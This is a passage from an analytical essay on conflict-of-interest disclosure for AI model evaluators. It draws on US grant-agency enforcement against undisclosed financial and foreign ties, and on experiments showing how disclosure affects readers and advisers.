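Once an evaluator has published a result, there is almost never a good reason to hide that it has a tie to a developer. Before then, a developer may reasonably want to keep a contract secret, because announcing it could reveal that a new model is coming. OpenAI may have had a similar reason to stay anonymous while Epoch was collecting problems. That reason no longer applied once Epoch publicly presented FrontierMath as a test of AI models, and it never justified keeping the mathematicians from knowing that an AI company was involved, since Epoch could have told them so without naming it.

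The terms of a tie deserve nearly as little protection. If a developer doesn't want competitors to know exactly what it pays, the evaluator could give a range. Clauses on who owns the test and who can edit or block the report contain no trade secrets and couldn't help criminals, and readers need them to interpret the findings. A finding of no serious problem is much weaker evidence if the developer could have stopped the evaluator from reporting one.

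Some findings should not be published because they would do real harm, such as a working method for making a pathogen or an attack on software that its maker has not yet repaired. But secrecy about findings can also mislead the public more than secrecy about other matters, even when every published report is accurate. If evaluators find serious problems in 10 of 20 models and developers block 8 of the 10 unfavourable reports, the public sees 12 reports, of which 10 (83 per cent) are favourable, although only half of all the reports were.

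For that reason, a developer's right to withhold dangerous or commercially valuable details should not extend to the evaluator's conclusion. An evaluator can nearly always state that a model failed a test of whether it would help with biological weapons without revealing the model's answers. Evidence too sensitive to publish can go to a government institute or a second evaluator, who can check whether it supports the conclusion.

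An evaluator who cannot get all of this from a developer can at least ask for the right to say that a restriction exists. METR had that right in November, so readers knew that most of the best evidence was missing and could be cautious. Epoch did not have it in November 2024, and readers of its announcement had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

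## What happened to those who did not disclose

A disclosure rule works only if someone checks what people report and penalizes omissions. US grant agencies have had a full set of penalties for decades. They rarely used these penalties against researchers who hid payments from drug companies, but after 2018 they pursued undisclosed foreign ties so hard that more than a hundred scientists lost their jobs.

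### The range of sanctions

| Sanction | What it involves | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Filing the missing information, and sometimes adding a notice to published work | Researcher |
| Special award conditions | Extra duties attached to grants, such as having an executive vouch for every disclosure | University |
| Repayment | Returning some or all of a grant | University |
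| Removal from a grant | Replacing the researcher, who may also lose the right to review other people's proposals | Researcher |
| Debarment | A ban on all federal grants and contracts for a fixed period | Researcher or company |
| Civil suit | A claim for up to three times the government's loss | Usually the university |
| Prosecution | Charges such as fraud, false statements or tax offences | Researcher |

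Under the policy in NIH's *Enforcement Actions*, the agency generally gives a university a chance to correct a problem before taking action, though it can attach conditions to grants in the meantime.

The table omits dismissal because a funding agency cannot dismiss a professor. Only the employer can, and it has a strong reason to keep the agency happy.

### How the financial-conflict rule was enforced

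The Public Health Service rule on fees and shares largely leaves it to universities to punish individuals. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires each institution to set up "adequate enforcement mechanisms" and provide for sanctions against employees, but a university that wants to keep a professor's grants has little incentive to be strict.

NIH's best-known intervention involved Charles Nemeroff, the Emory psychiatrist whom Senator Grassley accused of hiding speaking fees. The agency froze a $9.3 million grant, according to BioSpace's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Suspends Emory University Grant*, and from 8 October 2008 it imposed special conditions on every award to Emory. Emory told staff in a memo quoted by The Scientist that it would submit no NIH application until every investigator on the study had filed a disclosure. The rule was then 13 years old, and Policy & Medicine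 described this as the first time NIH had used such a tactic.

In response to the conditions, Emory University set up a central office that October to enforce its conflict of interest policies. Emory barred Nemeroff from receiving grants for two years, but let him accept payment from NIH for sitting on its review panels, provided he reported it. He moved to the University of Miami before the two years were up, and Emory's ban did not apply there. In May 2012 NIH awarded him a new five-year grant worth $401,675 a year, according to The Scientist's *Sanctioned Psychiatrist Off Restriction*. Grassley told NIH it was "troubling" that such people went on receiving scarce federal money, Inside Higher Ed reported.

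The three Harvard psychiatrists in Grassley's inquiry also kept their posts. In 2011 Harvard and Massachusetts General Hospital barred them from paid industry work for a year, required them to get permission for such work for the next two years, and delayed their promotion.

Nobody knows exactly how rare such penalties were because, as JD Supra points out, NIH generally does not publish details of the awards it suspends or terminates. The inspector general's reviews and the universities' own surveys describe late reports, unfinished bias reviews and requests for more information, but hardly any punishment. Researchers who left out a consulting fee in those years were unlikely to be punished unless a senator took an interest in their case.

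### NIH's campaign against hidden foreign ties

In 2018, NIH began looking for omissions itself. Its staff compared grant documents with published papers, in which scientists name their employers and thank their funders. When the two did not match, NIH emailed the scientist's university and asked it to investigate. Science's *Pall of Suspicion* (2023) reports that about 100 institutions received such requests.

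The agency's own count is in Valdez, Runko and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases*. By 12 June 2026 NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists and had raised 273 of them with their employers. Of those 273:

- 236 (86 per cent) had at least one serious violation, such as an undisclosed grant, talent programme award or shareholding.
- 214 (78 per cent) lost their place in NIH peer review.
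- 122 (45 per cent) resigned or lost their jobs.
- 57 (21 per cent) kept their jobs but their institutions excluded them from NIH grants.
- 10 (4 per cent) turned out to have committed no violation.

Mervis (2020), in *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe*, reported that 54 of the 189 scientists investigated by June 2020 had left their jobs. Another 26 reviews were still open. Most of the job losses came after the first wave of publicity.

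NIH staff found 135 of the 273 cases, institutions reported 85 themselves, and the FBI referred 53. Scientists lost their jobs in 54 per cent of the cases that institutions reported, compared with 35 per cent of the cases NIH found. "Self-disclosure" in these figures means disclosure by the employer, not the scientist, and some employers had probably decided to dismiss the scientist before they contacted NIH. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that owning up made things worse for scientists.

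Repayments in 55 cases totaled $39.6 million. The Justice Department settled six of those cases for a total of $17.7 million, and NIH recovered the rest through ordinary administrative processes, at an average of about $447,000 a case. Only three of the 273 scientists were convicted of a crime.

The accused had few ways to defend themselves. NIH dealt with the university, which held the grant. People interviewed for GAO's *Research Security* (2026) said universities may put their relationship with the agency ahead of defending their staff. A scientist can appeal to NIH without the university's help, but agency officials told GAO that nobody ever had. One interviewee added that universities' internal appeals often give the accused too little information to dispute the charge.

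### Why NSF acted against so few

NSF's list was much shorter. In *Foreign Interference in National Science Foundation Funding and Grant Making Processes*, Keiser (2021) counted about 23 researchers at about 21 institutions between 2019 and 2021. NSF had suspended about 24 awards, terminated about 16 and recovered $7.9 million. It had debarred four researchers, and five more had agreed to forgo federal funding after NSF proposed to debar them.

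NIH funds more than 300,000 researchers, according to The Washington Times (2020), and NSF supports about 200,000 people a year, including students, according to its Office of Inspector General. By those figures, NIH raised concerns about roughly one researcher in 1,100, and NSF acted against roughly one person in 8,700. The NIH cases cover more years and include people who kept their grants, so the true gap is smaller, but there is probably still a gap.

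Much of the difference between NSF and NIH probably comes from who was investigating. NSF acted on recommendations from its inspector general, whose investigators also handle plagiarism, embezzlement and crimes in Antarctica. Research Professional News' *Funder’s office of investigations says it has seen huge surge in referrals* reports that Allison Lerner, the inspector general at the time, told Congress that undisclosed foreign ties by then made up about 63 per cent of the caseload and had "overwhelmed" a team of 20. NIH also has a larger budget, and biomedical researchers may have had more foreign ties to hide. One cannot separate these explanations without knowing how many ties went undeclared at each agency.

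NSF's penalties have also varied in ways that are hard to defend. NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) describes a professor who belonged to a malign foreign talent programme, held a post at a university with potential military ties, and had taken on more foreign grants than there was time to carry out, but disclosed none of this in an NSF proposal. The university returned the whole award, more than $347,000, and the Office's *Case Closeout Memorandum* (2025) records "no further action taken". In the same six months NSF debarred a graduate student for a year for falsifying an image and a firefighter for three years for submitting forged medical documents. JASON had urged NSF in 2019 to treat non-disclosure like scientific misconduct, but in this case the professor was treated more leniently than the student.

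### Three prosecutions under the China Initiative

The Justice Department's separate China Initiative, announced in November 2018, was meant to counter economic espionage, but it also led to charges against academics who had stolen nothing and were accused of hiding their ties to China.

Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, had a contract with Wuhan University of Technology that offered up to $50,000 a month, living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. He told Defense Department investigators that he had never been asked to join the Thousand Talents Plan, and caused Harvard to give NIH a false account of the relationship. In December 2021 a jury convicted him on six counts, two for these false statements and four concerning tax returns and a Chinese bank account. The judge sentenced him in 2023 to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months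 of home confinement and a $50,000 fine.

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was arrested in January 2021. Prosecutors alleged that Chen had hidden Chinese affiliations when applying for a grant from the Department of Energy. MIT paid for the defence. A year later the prosecutors dropped every charge, saying they could no longer prove their case. Energy Department officials had reportedly told them that the application form had not required Chen to list the affiliations and that the department would have awarded the grant anyway.

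The FBI arrested Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, in August 2019 over an alleged post at Fuzhou University. A jury convicted him in 2022 on three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions, partly because the Department of Energy and NSF had received the research they paid for. In July 2024 an appeals court reversed the false statement conviction by two votes to one. Tao had made the statement on a conflict of interest form he gave to the university, and the government had not shown that it could have influenced any funding decision by either agency.

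Lieber gave false answers to direct questions, whereas the charges against Chen and Tao depended on what a form required and whether the answer mattered to the agency. The government could not prove either beyond a reasonable doubt. Vague disclosure terms could therefore lead to an honest scientist's arrest or give a dishonest one an excuse for not disclosing.

Outcomes in other academic cases were just as uneven. The law firm Choate noted in 2021 that a court had acquitted Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, and that prosecutors had dropped visa fraud charges against several other defendants. Xiao-Jiang Li of Emory, one of the three convicted scientists on NIH's list, received a year's probation for filing a false tax return. The third, Song Guo Zheng of Ohio State, admitted lying on applications so he could use about $4.1 million in NIH grants to build up China's expertise.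 The Michigan Star's *Former Ohio State Professor Sentenced to Prison for Lying About China Ties* reports that he was sentenced to 37 months in prison and ordered to repay $3.4 million to NIH.

The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had seen no sign that bias had influenced its decisions, but accepted that the name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

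### When the institution pays

Civil suits have a lower standard of proof than criminal cases, and the government can sue the university, which has more money than a professor. Its main tool is the False Claims Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. *Statement for the Record* (Jenny, 2026) explains that a grant application can be such a claim, and that leaving out important information can make it false. The omission must have been capable of influencing the payment, and the applicant must have been at least reckless, so carelessness isn't enough. The government can then recover three times its losses plus penalties. The loss is hard to measure when the agency got the research it paid for, as often happens.

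A whistleblower who brings a successful case may receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Whistleblowers used to be mostly insiders, but Jenny notes that people who search public data for discrepancies now file cases too. The reward gives outsiders a financial reason to check disclosures, which the financial-conflict rule never did.

The Van Andel Research Institute in Michigan has paid two federal settlements over non-disclosure. The first, announced by the Department of Justice (2019), was for $5.5 million and concerned Chinese grants to two of its researchers. The government alleged that staff noticed some of these grants while checking a press release, deleted them from it, and did not tell NIH. Van Andel later wrote to NIH that it did not have to disclose the grants because they did not overlap with NIH's, allegedly without knowing whether that was true. A month after the settlement,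 customs officers in Detroit stopped a former Van Andel researcher with undeclared biological samples, which led to a second investigation. The Department of Justice (2021) then announced a $1.1 million settlement over undisclosed samples, collaboration and support for a talent programme application. NIH also required a senior manager to personally certify that the institute's disclosures of other support were accurate.

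The Department of Justice's *Stanford University Agrees to Pay $1.9 Million to Resolve Allegations* reports that Stanford settled in 2023 over claims that it left 12 faculty members' foreign funding out of proposals to the armed forces, NASA and NSF. The Cleveland Clinic paid the largest sum, $7.6 million in 2024, because it had allegedly failed to tell NIH that the lead researcher on three grants had foreign funding that already required some of the researcher's time. According to the Department of Justice's *Cleveland Clinic to Pay Over $7 Million to Settle Allegations*, the settlement also covered employees who shared passwords for NIH's reporting system. The settlement agreement counts half of the sum as restitution.

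Some universities settled similar allegations on other terms. Ohio State paid $875,689 in 2022 over allegations that a professor's foreign job, talent programme membership and grant had not been disclosed. The Department of Justice's *Ohio State University Pays Over $875,000 to Resolve Allegations* describes these as "civil allegations" and does not name the False Claims Act. In 2024 the State University of New York's research foundation paid $313,574 over a scientist at Albany who had not disclosed a post at Wuhan University, membership of a talent programme and Chinese grants. The university dismissed the scientist during the investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Research Foundation Pays $313,574 To Resolve Claims*.

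Ohio State's second payment, of $2.1 million, is the most revealing. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, dated 31 August 2026, alleges that Professor C.K. Shum had listed Chinese posts in annual reports to his university department since at least 2014, but that the university left them out of its applications to NASA and NSF. It also alleges that Ohio State learned in September 2019 that Shum belonged to a Thousand Talents programme and told the agencies only in 2023. The university denies the allegations and, in a reply quoted by Higher Ed Dive, says it reported the professor of its own accord. If the government is right about the annual reports, Shum disclosed those posts to the university, which did not pass the information on in its applications. The whole sum is restitution, and the agreement expressly leaves open any liability under the False Claims Act.

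These seven settlements total about $19.4 million, and none involved a finding of liability. For a university of Stanford's size, $1.9 million is a small sum, but having to put an executive's name on every disclosure may make it more careful. The Act also covers undisclosed domestic ties. In 2025 an AI company in San Jose agreed to pay $1.5 million because it had allegedly failed to disclose that venture capital firms owned most of it, which made it ineligible for its NSF small-business grant.

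### Fear, departures and the question of discrimination

Of the 273 scientists whose employers NIH contacted about them, 202 had identified themselves as Asian, and 243 of the cases concerned China. The effects spread well beyond this group. Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists at leading American universities for *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (2021). About 51 per cent of those of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance, compared with 12 per cent of the others.

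Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying. Frightened people may have been more likely to respond, so these percentages could be too high for the whole group. Xie and colleagues also tracked the addresses on published papers and found that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose from about 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. The rise began long before the China Initiative started in 2018 and had other causes, including China's growing research budgets and the pandemic, but it accelerated after the initiative began.

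GAO looked for discrimination in the agencies' reviews. Its January 2026 report identifies five safeguards: written procedures, demographic data, several levels of review, staff training and a public commitment from leaders. The Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA, NIH and NSF each had some of them, but none had assessed whether its safeguards worked. NIH and NASA gave their staff no training on discrimination in these reviews. NASA abolished the office responsible for the reviews in April 2025. NIH and NASA accepted GAO's recommendation to assess their safeguards, and NSF said it would consider it. The Department of Energy disagreed, saying it had designed its process to prevent discrimination.

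Only NIH had data on race that GAO could analyse. GAO found that the likelihood of investigation differed by race, even after adjusting for citizenship and the year of the allegation. But allegations against Asian scientists were about as likely to end in a finding of a serious violation as allegations against others, and GAO found no significant racial difference in who lost their jobs. This is evidence against bias in how NIH judged its cases, because if NIH had accused Asian scientists on weaker evidence, fewer of those allegations should have ended in such findings. It is much weaker evidence about where NIH chose to look. If NIH searched mainly for Chinese ties, a scientist who hid a Swiss grant may never have entered the data.

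### The case for the crackdown

Defenders of the campaign can point out that the hidden ties were real. NIH found undisclosed grants in 197 of its 273 cases and undisclosed talent programme awards in 140. These omissions are more serious than forgetting to list an honorary title. One professor in Keiser's memo founded a company that won NSF money for research the professor knew had already been done abroad, then gave investigators falsified timesheets. Every undisclosed grant also gave its holder an unfair advantage over applicants who had reported their commitments honestly.

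NIH picked those 273 cases from 721 allegations, so the high rate of violations among them cannot be applied to everyone it suspected, let alone to everyone with a Chinese collaborator. The word "serious" also covers both a secret laboratory and a grant that a confused researcher thought irrelevant. Still, even if a third of the serious violations were innocent mistakes, more than 150 would remain.

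Some evidence suggests that behaviour changed. New cases peaked in 2019 and have fallen since. Institutions also reported cases more often, and 65 of the 85 they reported date from 2020 or later. Valdez, Runko and colleagues (2025) counted 691 allegations and 271 cases raised with employers by early December 2025, so in the next six months NIH received 30 more allegations but contacted employers about only two more scientists. Researchers may have become more honest or given up their foreign ties. NIH may also have run out of easy cases, and the FBI now refers fewer.

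When the Justice Department considered an amnesty for academics who came forward, the National Association of Scholars' *Cracking Down on Illegal Ties to China* argued that it would embolden others to form such ties without fear of prosecution. The argument seems right about people who conceal ties on purpose and expect further amnesties, but it is less persuasive about people who never understood the disclosure form, since an amnesty would give them a reason to correct it.

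Some institutions have cut foreign research ties instead of relying on disclosure. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their relationships with foreign institutions or risk losing federal funds. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that universities severed ties in response. Ending these relationships removes the risk of a hidden conflict in them, but also ends any research they produced.

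### Probability times penalty

In the simplest model, deterrence equals the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. Suppose 1,000 researchers each fail to disclose a tie. One agency catches a single researcher and ends a career worth $2 million. Another checks half of the disclosure forms and fines each of the 500 researchers it catches $4,000. The expected cost per researcher is $2,000 in both cases, so under this model the two policies deter equally well.

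The two policies would affect honest people very differently. If 100 of the 1,000 left out the tie because they misread the form, about 50 of them would pay $4,000 under the second policy, learn what the form meant and get it right next year. Under the first policy, there is a one-in-ten chance that the ruined researcher is one of the 100, and the rest would keep making the mistake because nobody had told them about it.

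The severe policy also frightens people more than its expected cost suggests. On a standard model of risk aversion (logarithmic utility), someone with $2.2 million in savings and future earnings would pay about $5,300 to escape a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $2 million, but only about $2,000 to escape a 50% chance of losing $4,000. That person would keep a foreign collaboration worth $4,000 to them under the mild policy but drop it under the severe one. If the rules are clear, an honest researcher can avoid the danger by filling in the form correctly. If they are unclear, the only safe course is to drop the collaboration, which many scientists of Chinese descent seem to have considered.

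People who deliberately hide a tie may ignore even a severe penalty, because they often assume they will not be caught. Criminologists have generally found that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. But a $4,000 fine would not have deterred someone hiding the truth to win $4.1 million in grants, so a sensible policy needs heavy penalties for proven lies as well as light ones for first omissions.

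Nobody knows how likely researchers were to be caught. Over eight years, NIH found 8 per cent of its researchers with serious undisclosed foreign ties if there were 3,000 of them, or 79 per cent if there were only 300. The chance was evidently low for financial conflicts, given how little anyone checked. The third premise, that someone checks and failure to disclose has consequences, was therefore mostly false for drug company fees. It became true for foreign ties after 2018, at least for ties to China, but the checking was selective and the consequences often fell on people whose employers did not defend them.

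AI evaluators have so far faced little beyond public criticism. This resembles the severe policy, because most omissions would go unnoticed without a payment record to check them against, but a small nonprofit could lose its reputation and its funders if one were discovered. Epoch AI survived the FrontierMath affair with an apology and better rules. An evaluator with fewer supporters might not have survived, and others who saw it fail could conclude that keeping quiet about an old omission was safer than correcting it.

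## How disclosure affects readers and the people who disclose

Penalties and payment records can get evaluators to report their ties, but reporting protects people only if readers know how to use the information. The case for disclosure rests on the assumptions that readers will adjust their trust by the right amount and that declaring a tie does not make an evaluator less careful. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly on doctors, patients and students, and neither holds reliably.

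### What a correct adjustment requires

In the earlier hypothetical example, a reader who starts at even odds should be about 82 per cent confident that a model is safe if an evaluator with no ties passes it, but only 62 per cent if a friendly evaluator does.

A stricter evaluator might have the same tie as the friendly one but be less influenced by it, passing 91 per cent of safe models and 25 per cent of unsafe ones. A favourable report from this evaluator should leave the reader about 78 per cent confident that the model is safe. Both evaluators would publish the same disclosure statement, which would not reveal their error rates.

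Without those rates, a reader cannot tell which mistake to avoid. With the friendly evaluator, ignoring the tie is a bad error, while discarding the report and staying at 50 per cent is a fairly small one. With the stricter evaluator, ignoring the tie is a trivial error and discarding the report is a large one.

Knowing the average effect of ties would help readers a great deal. Suppose an evaluator with no ties tests 200 models, half of them safe, and passes 90 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones. Suppose also that readers know only that friendly evaluators pass 1.34 times as many, the ratio Lundh and colleagues found for favourable conclusions in sponsored medical studies. A friendly evaluator would then pass about 147. If the extra 37 were all unsafe, readers should be 61 per cent confident that a model it passed is safe. If the 37 included the 10 remaining safe models, they should be 68 per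 cent confident. Both figures are close to the correct 62 per cent. Nobody has measured such a ratio for AI evaluators, so their readers have to guess.

### Doctors who marked down company trials

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how doctors make this guess in a 2012 experiment with 269 American specialists in internal medicine. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* reports that each doctor read three short abstracts about invented drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The trials varied in rigour (low, medium or high) and in the funding statement, which named the National Institutes of Health, named a large drug company or was missing.

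In a study by Kesselheim's team, doctors recognised the more rigorous trials. But they found company-funded trials less credible, and were less willing to act on them, than equally rigorous trials with government funding or no stated funder. It worried the team that this held even for large, well-designed trials. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) reports that the team thought a trial's rigour should count for more than its funder.

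The doctors may have been right to mark down company trials, though. The Incidental Economist points out that an abstract cannot reveal withheld data, unpublished failures or a ghostwriter, so a reader who thinks these are more common in company trials has a reason to mark down one that looks sound. The experiment could not show how large the discount should be, because the drugs were invented and had no true effect to compare with the doctors' beliefs. A sensible discount would be smaller for a trial whose design left less room for bias. Marking down every company trial by a similar amount would give companies little reason to run better ones.

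The experiment may also have exaggerated how much doctors care about who funds a trial, because participants could tell which answer would look responsible. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), they knew that the trials were not real and that the researchers were studying reactions to funding.

Other doctors barely reacted to disclosure. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding did not change how they rated the reliability or relevance of a trial of an invented antipsychotic. That result contrasted sharply with their stated attitudes to the industry. Psychiatrists who met company representatives or took company money found the trial more credible, so a reader's own ties may matter more than the author's. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*,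 a three-arm trial among general practitioners, also found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in the conclusions.

### Journal reviewers who changed nothing

The best test of how disclosure affects expert readers is *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), which followed 838 reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* for more than three years during their ordinary work. For each manuscript, the researchers sent the authors' conflict of interest declarations to some reviewers and not to others, so they could compare opinions of the same paper.

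When authors had declared a conflict of interest, reviewers who were given the declaration scored the paper an average of 2.96 out of 5, and reviewers who were not scored it 2.85. The difference could easily be chance (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.26), and the scores give no sign that disclosure made reviewers stricter. In a survey afterwards, 78 per cent of those who had received the declarations remembered seeing them. Reviewers thought that conflicts of interest were important and were confident that they could correct for them.

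The result is a little less damning than it looks, because the journal's form counted almost any funding as a conflict. Of the 525 manuscripts with a declared conflict, 140 reported government money and only 115 reported commercial money. Reviewers have little reason to mark down a paper for a government grant. For the commercially funded papers, the averages were 2.88 and 2.85, with an interval for the difference from −0.24 to 0.30, so reviewers may have marked these down slightly. But even a drop of 0.24 would be smaller than the 0.4 points that the journal's editors had typically said would change their decision.

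John and colleagues thought the lack of effect was unsurprising because nobody had told reviewers how to respond. A reviewer who learns of a serious conflict could recommend rejection, check the methods more closely or ask for another expert, but the profession hasn't agreed on which to do. An official who reads that an evaluator received free computing power from a developer also has no agreed way to respond.

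### Patients who learned of the payments and trusted their doctors anyway

In 2015 and 2016, researchers at a large US academic hospital ran an experiment with 1,903 outpatients whose doctors had each earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Some patients received a reminder letter that disclosed the doctor's financial ties, and others received one without the disclosure. Some of the disclosures also explained the risks or benefits of such ties.

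The disclosure did not lead more patients to cancel or miss their appointments. Among the 867 who attended and answered a survey, those who had received the disclosure knew more about their doctor's ties but did not trust the doctor or the hospital significantly less. The explanations made no difference either. The survey could not measure whether patients became more careful about a particular prescription, which would have been the most useful response. About a third of those eligible did not answer the survey, and they may have felt differently.

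Disclosure can increase trust. Sah (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, studied recorded consultations in which surgeons admitted that surgeons tend to favour surgery, and ran a laboratory experiment on the same question. Patients who heard this admission trusted the doctor more and were more likely to choose the treatment in that doctor's specialty. They may reasonably have taken the admission as a sign of honesty, but an honest surgeon can still be biased towards surgery.

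### Why readers react so differently

The setting explains much of the variation. Kesselheim's doctors compared several abstracts with different funders, which drew attention to the funding, whereas a journal reviewer usually sees one paper at a time. John and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which each doctor saw only one abstract and the disclosure had no effect. Readers also had different amounts of information. A doctor with only an abstract has little besides the funder's name to suggest hidden problems, but a reviewer can look for them in the full paper and may feel no need of the declaration. Patients had a relationship with the person disclosing, and people often accept that doctors in general are biased but make an exception for their own.

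Someone who takes a warning seriously may still be unable to act on it. In an experiment described in Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 112 students answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States, for a chance to win $100. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, some that the person wanted them to answer too low, and others that it was random. Their answers moved strongly towards the suggestions, and the warnings had no significant effect. An evaluator's headline figure could influence readers in the same way. A reader who has seen an estimate that a company's progress has roughly doubled will probably keep thinking in terms of a doubling, whatever disclosure accompanies it.

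### Advisers who gave worse advice after disclosing

The experiment that did most to undermine confidence in disclosure had people guess the value of coins in jars. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) used it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* to argue that readers discount biased advice too little and that disclosure can make the advice more biased. Cain's dissertation gives the details. The 147 participants were Carnegie Mellon students. Guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for an accurate guess. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and gave a guesser a written suggestion.

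In one group, advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when it was too high, and guessers in only one of these groups learned of this. The six jars held an average of $18.16.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
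| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, although their private estimates hardly changed. Guessers who knew about the conflict moved further from the advice than those who did not, but only by about $2.50, which was not a statistically significant difference. Their guesses were also less accurate, although the average was almost exactly right because guesses that were far too high offset others that were far too low.

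Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested two explanations. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who expects the advice to be discounted exaggerates it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which an adviser feels freer to give biased advice because the recipient has been warned. Moral licensing seems the greater danger in AI evaluation. Few evaluators would deliberately overstate a model's safety to offset their readers' suspicions, but one who has declared a tie to the developer might feel the matter is settled and stop after five attempts to elicit a dangerous capability when twenty were needed.

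The coin-jar experiment was small, with only 21 to 24 advisers in each group, and the advisers were anonymous students with a few dollars at stake. Nearly everyone underestimated the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought guessers closer to the truth, which is why the undisclosed conflict appears to have done no harm. When Cain instead measured errors against what unbiased advisers thought the jars were worth, the average error was $3.41 with unbiased advice, $4.52 with an undisclosed conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

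A second experiment had 261 participants and used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better than coins. Each adviser kept the same partner for four rounds and had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average, while those with a conflict suggested about $236,000 when it was undisclosed and $255,000 when it was disclosed.

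### Replications and disputes

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, got the same result with a different task. Ninety-seven advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, and advised partners who could see only a small corner of it. Advisers earned more if their partners guessed too high. They overstated the number by 29 dots on average when the conflict was hidden and by 92 when they had to disclose it. Partners said they trusted disclosed advice less, but because they had almost nothing else to rely on, they still overestimated by an average of 100 dots, compared with 14 when the conflict was hidden.

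Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the coin-jar task online and found the same pattern in people's errors. This confirms that people correct poorly for biased advice, but it does not retest whether disclosure makes advisers more biased, because Robertson simulated the advice from the averages in the 2005 experiment. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars and gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Their work is useful partly because it is independent of Cain, Loewenstein and Sah, who wrote much of the other research on these harmful effects, often together.

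*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes three other studies in which disclosure reduced bias, and tries to explain the disagreement. Koch and Schmidt let advisers build reputations and gave the people they advised feedback. Church and Kuang let investors punish bad advice. In a later study, Sah reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first. Cain and Banker object that bad advice in these experiments was often provably false, because advisers knew the right answer or a narrow range around it. They argue that disclosure therefore exposed liars, whereas real experts are more often sincerely biased about questions with no clear answer. Cain was defending earlier work against its critics, but the objection is consistent with how the experiments were designed. Church and Kuang also conceded that punishment would be less effective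 where nobody could tell bias from bad luck.

Like the coin-jar advisers, AI evaluators usually have plenty of room for sincere bias, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic's progress showed. But evaluators work under their own names for years, and their readers include rivals. Disclosure is therefore most likely to license bias in choices that outsiders never see, such as when to stop testing, and less likely to do so in a published estimate that includes its method.

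### When people can refuse the conflict

Sah and Loewenstein then reversed the result of the dot experiment by changing one feature. They let 101 new advisers choose between being paid for an accurate guess and being paid more for a guess that was far too high. When nobody would learn of the choice, 63 per cent took the conflicted payment. When they had to disclose it, 33 per cent did. With disclosure, average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of partners who guessed correctly rose from 14 to 35 per cent.

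A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group who could decide whether to disclose. The conflicted payment was chosen by 39 per cent of advisers without disclosure, 16 per cent with compulsory disclosure and 24 per cent with voluntary disclosure. Every adviser in the voluntary group who turned down the conflicted payment disclosed having done so. Voluntary disclosure probably worked so well because partners were told when an adviser had declined to disclose. Readers of an AI evaluation with no disclosure statement get no such notice and may not realise that anything is missing. Requiring evaluators to complete a disclosure form even when the answer is "none" would solve this problem.

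Advisers who kept the conflict of interest gave badly biased advice with or without disclosure, but disclosure did not make the bias significantly worse. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people feel entitled to give biased advice after disclosing a conflict only when they had no choice about having it. This explanation is tentative because the groups were small (only 14 advisers accepted the conflict under compulsory disclosure).

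Disclosure may work better on ties that evaluators and their staff can give up, because having to publish those ties gives them a reason to do so. Staff can sell shares in a developer, for example, and METR already refuses donations from developers' employees. But no evaluator can avoid needing the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and disclosure has backfired when the conflict was unavoidable.

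### The pressure to go along with disclosed advice

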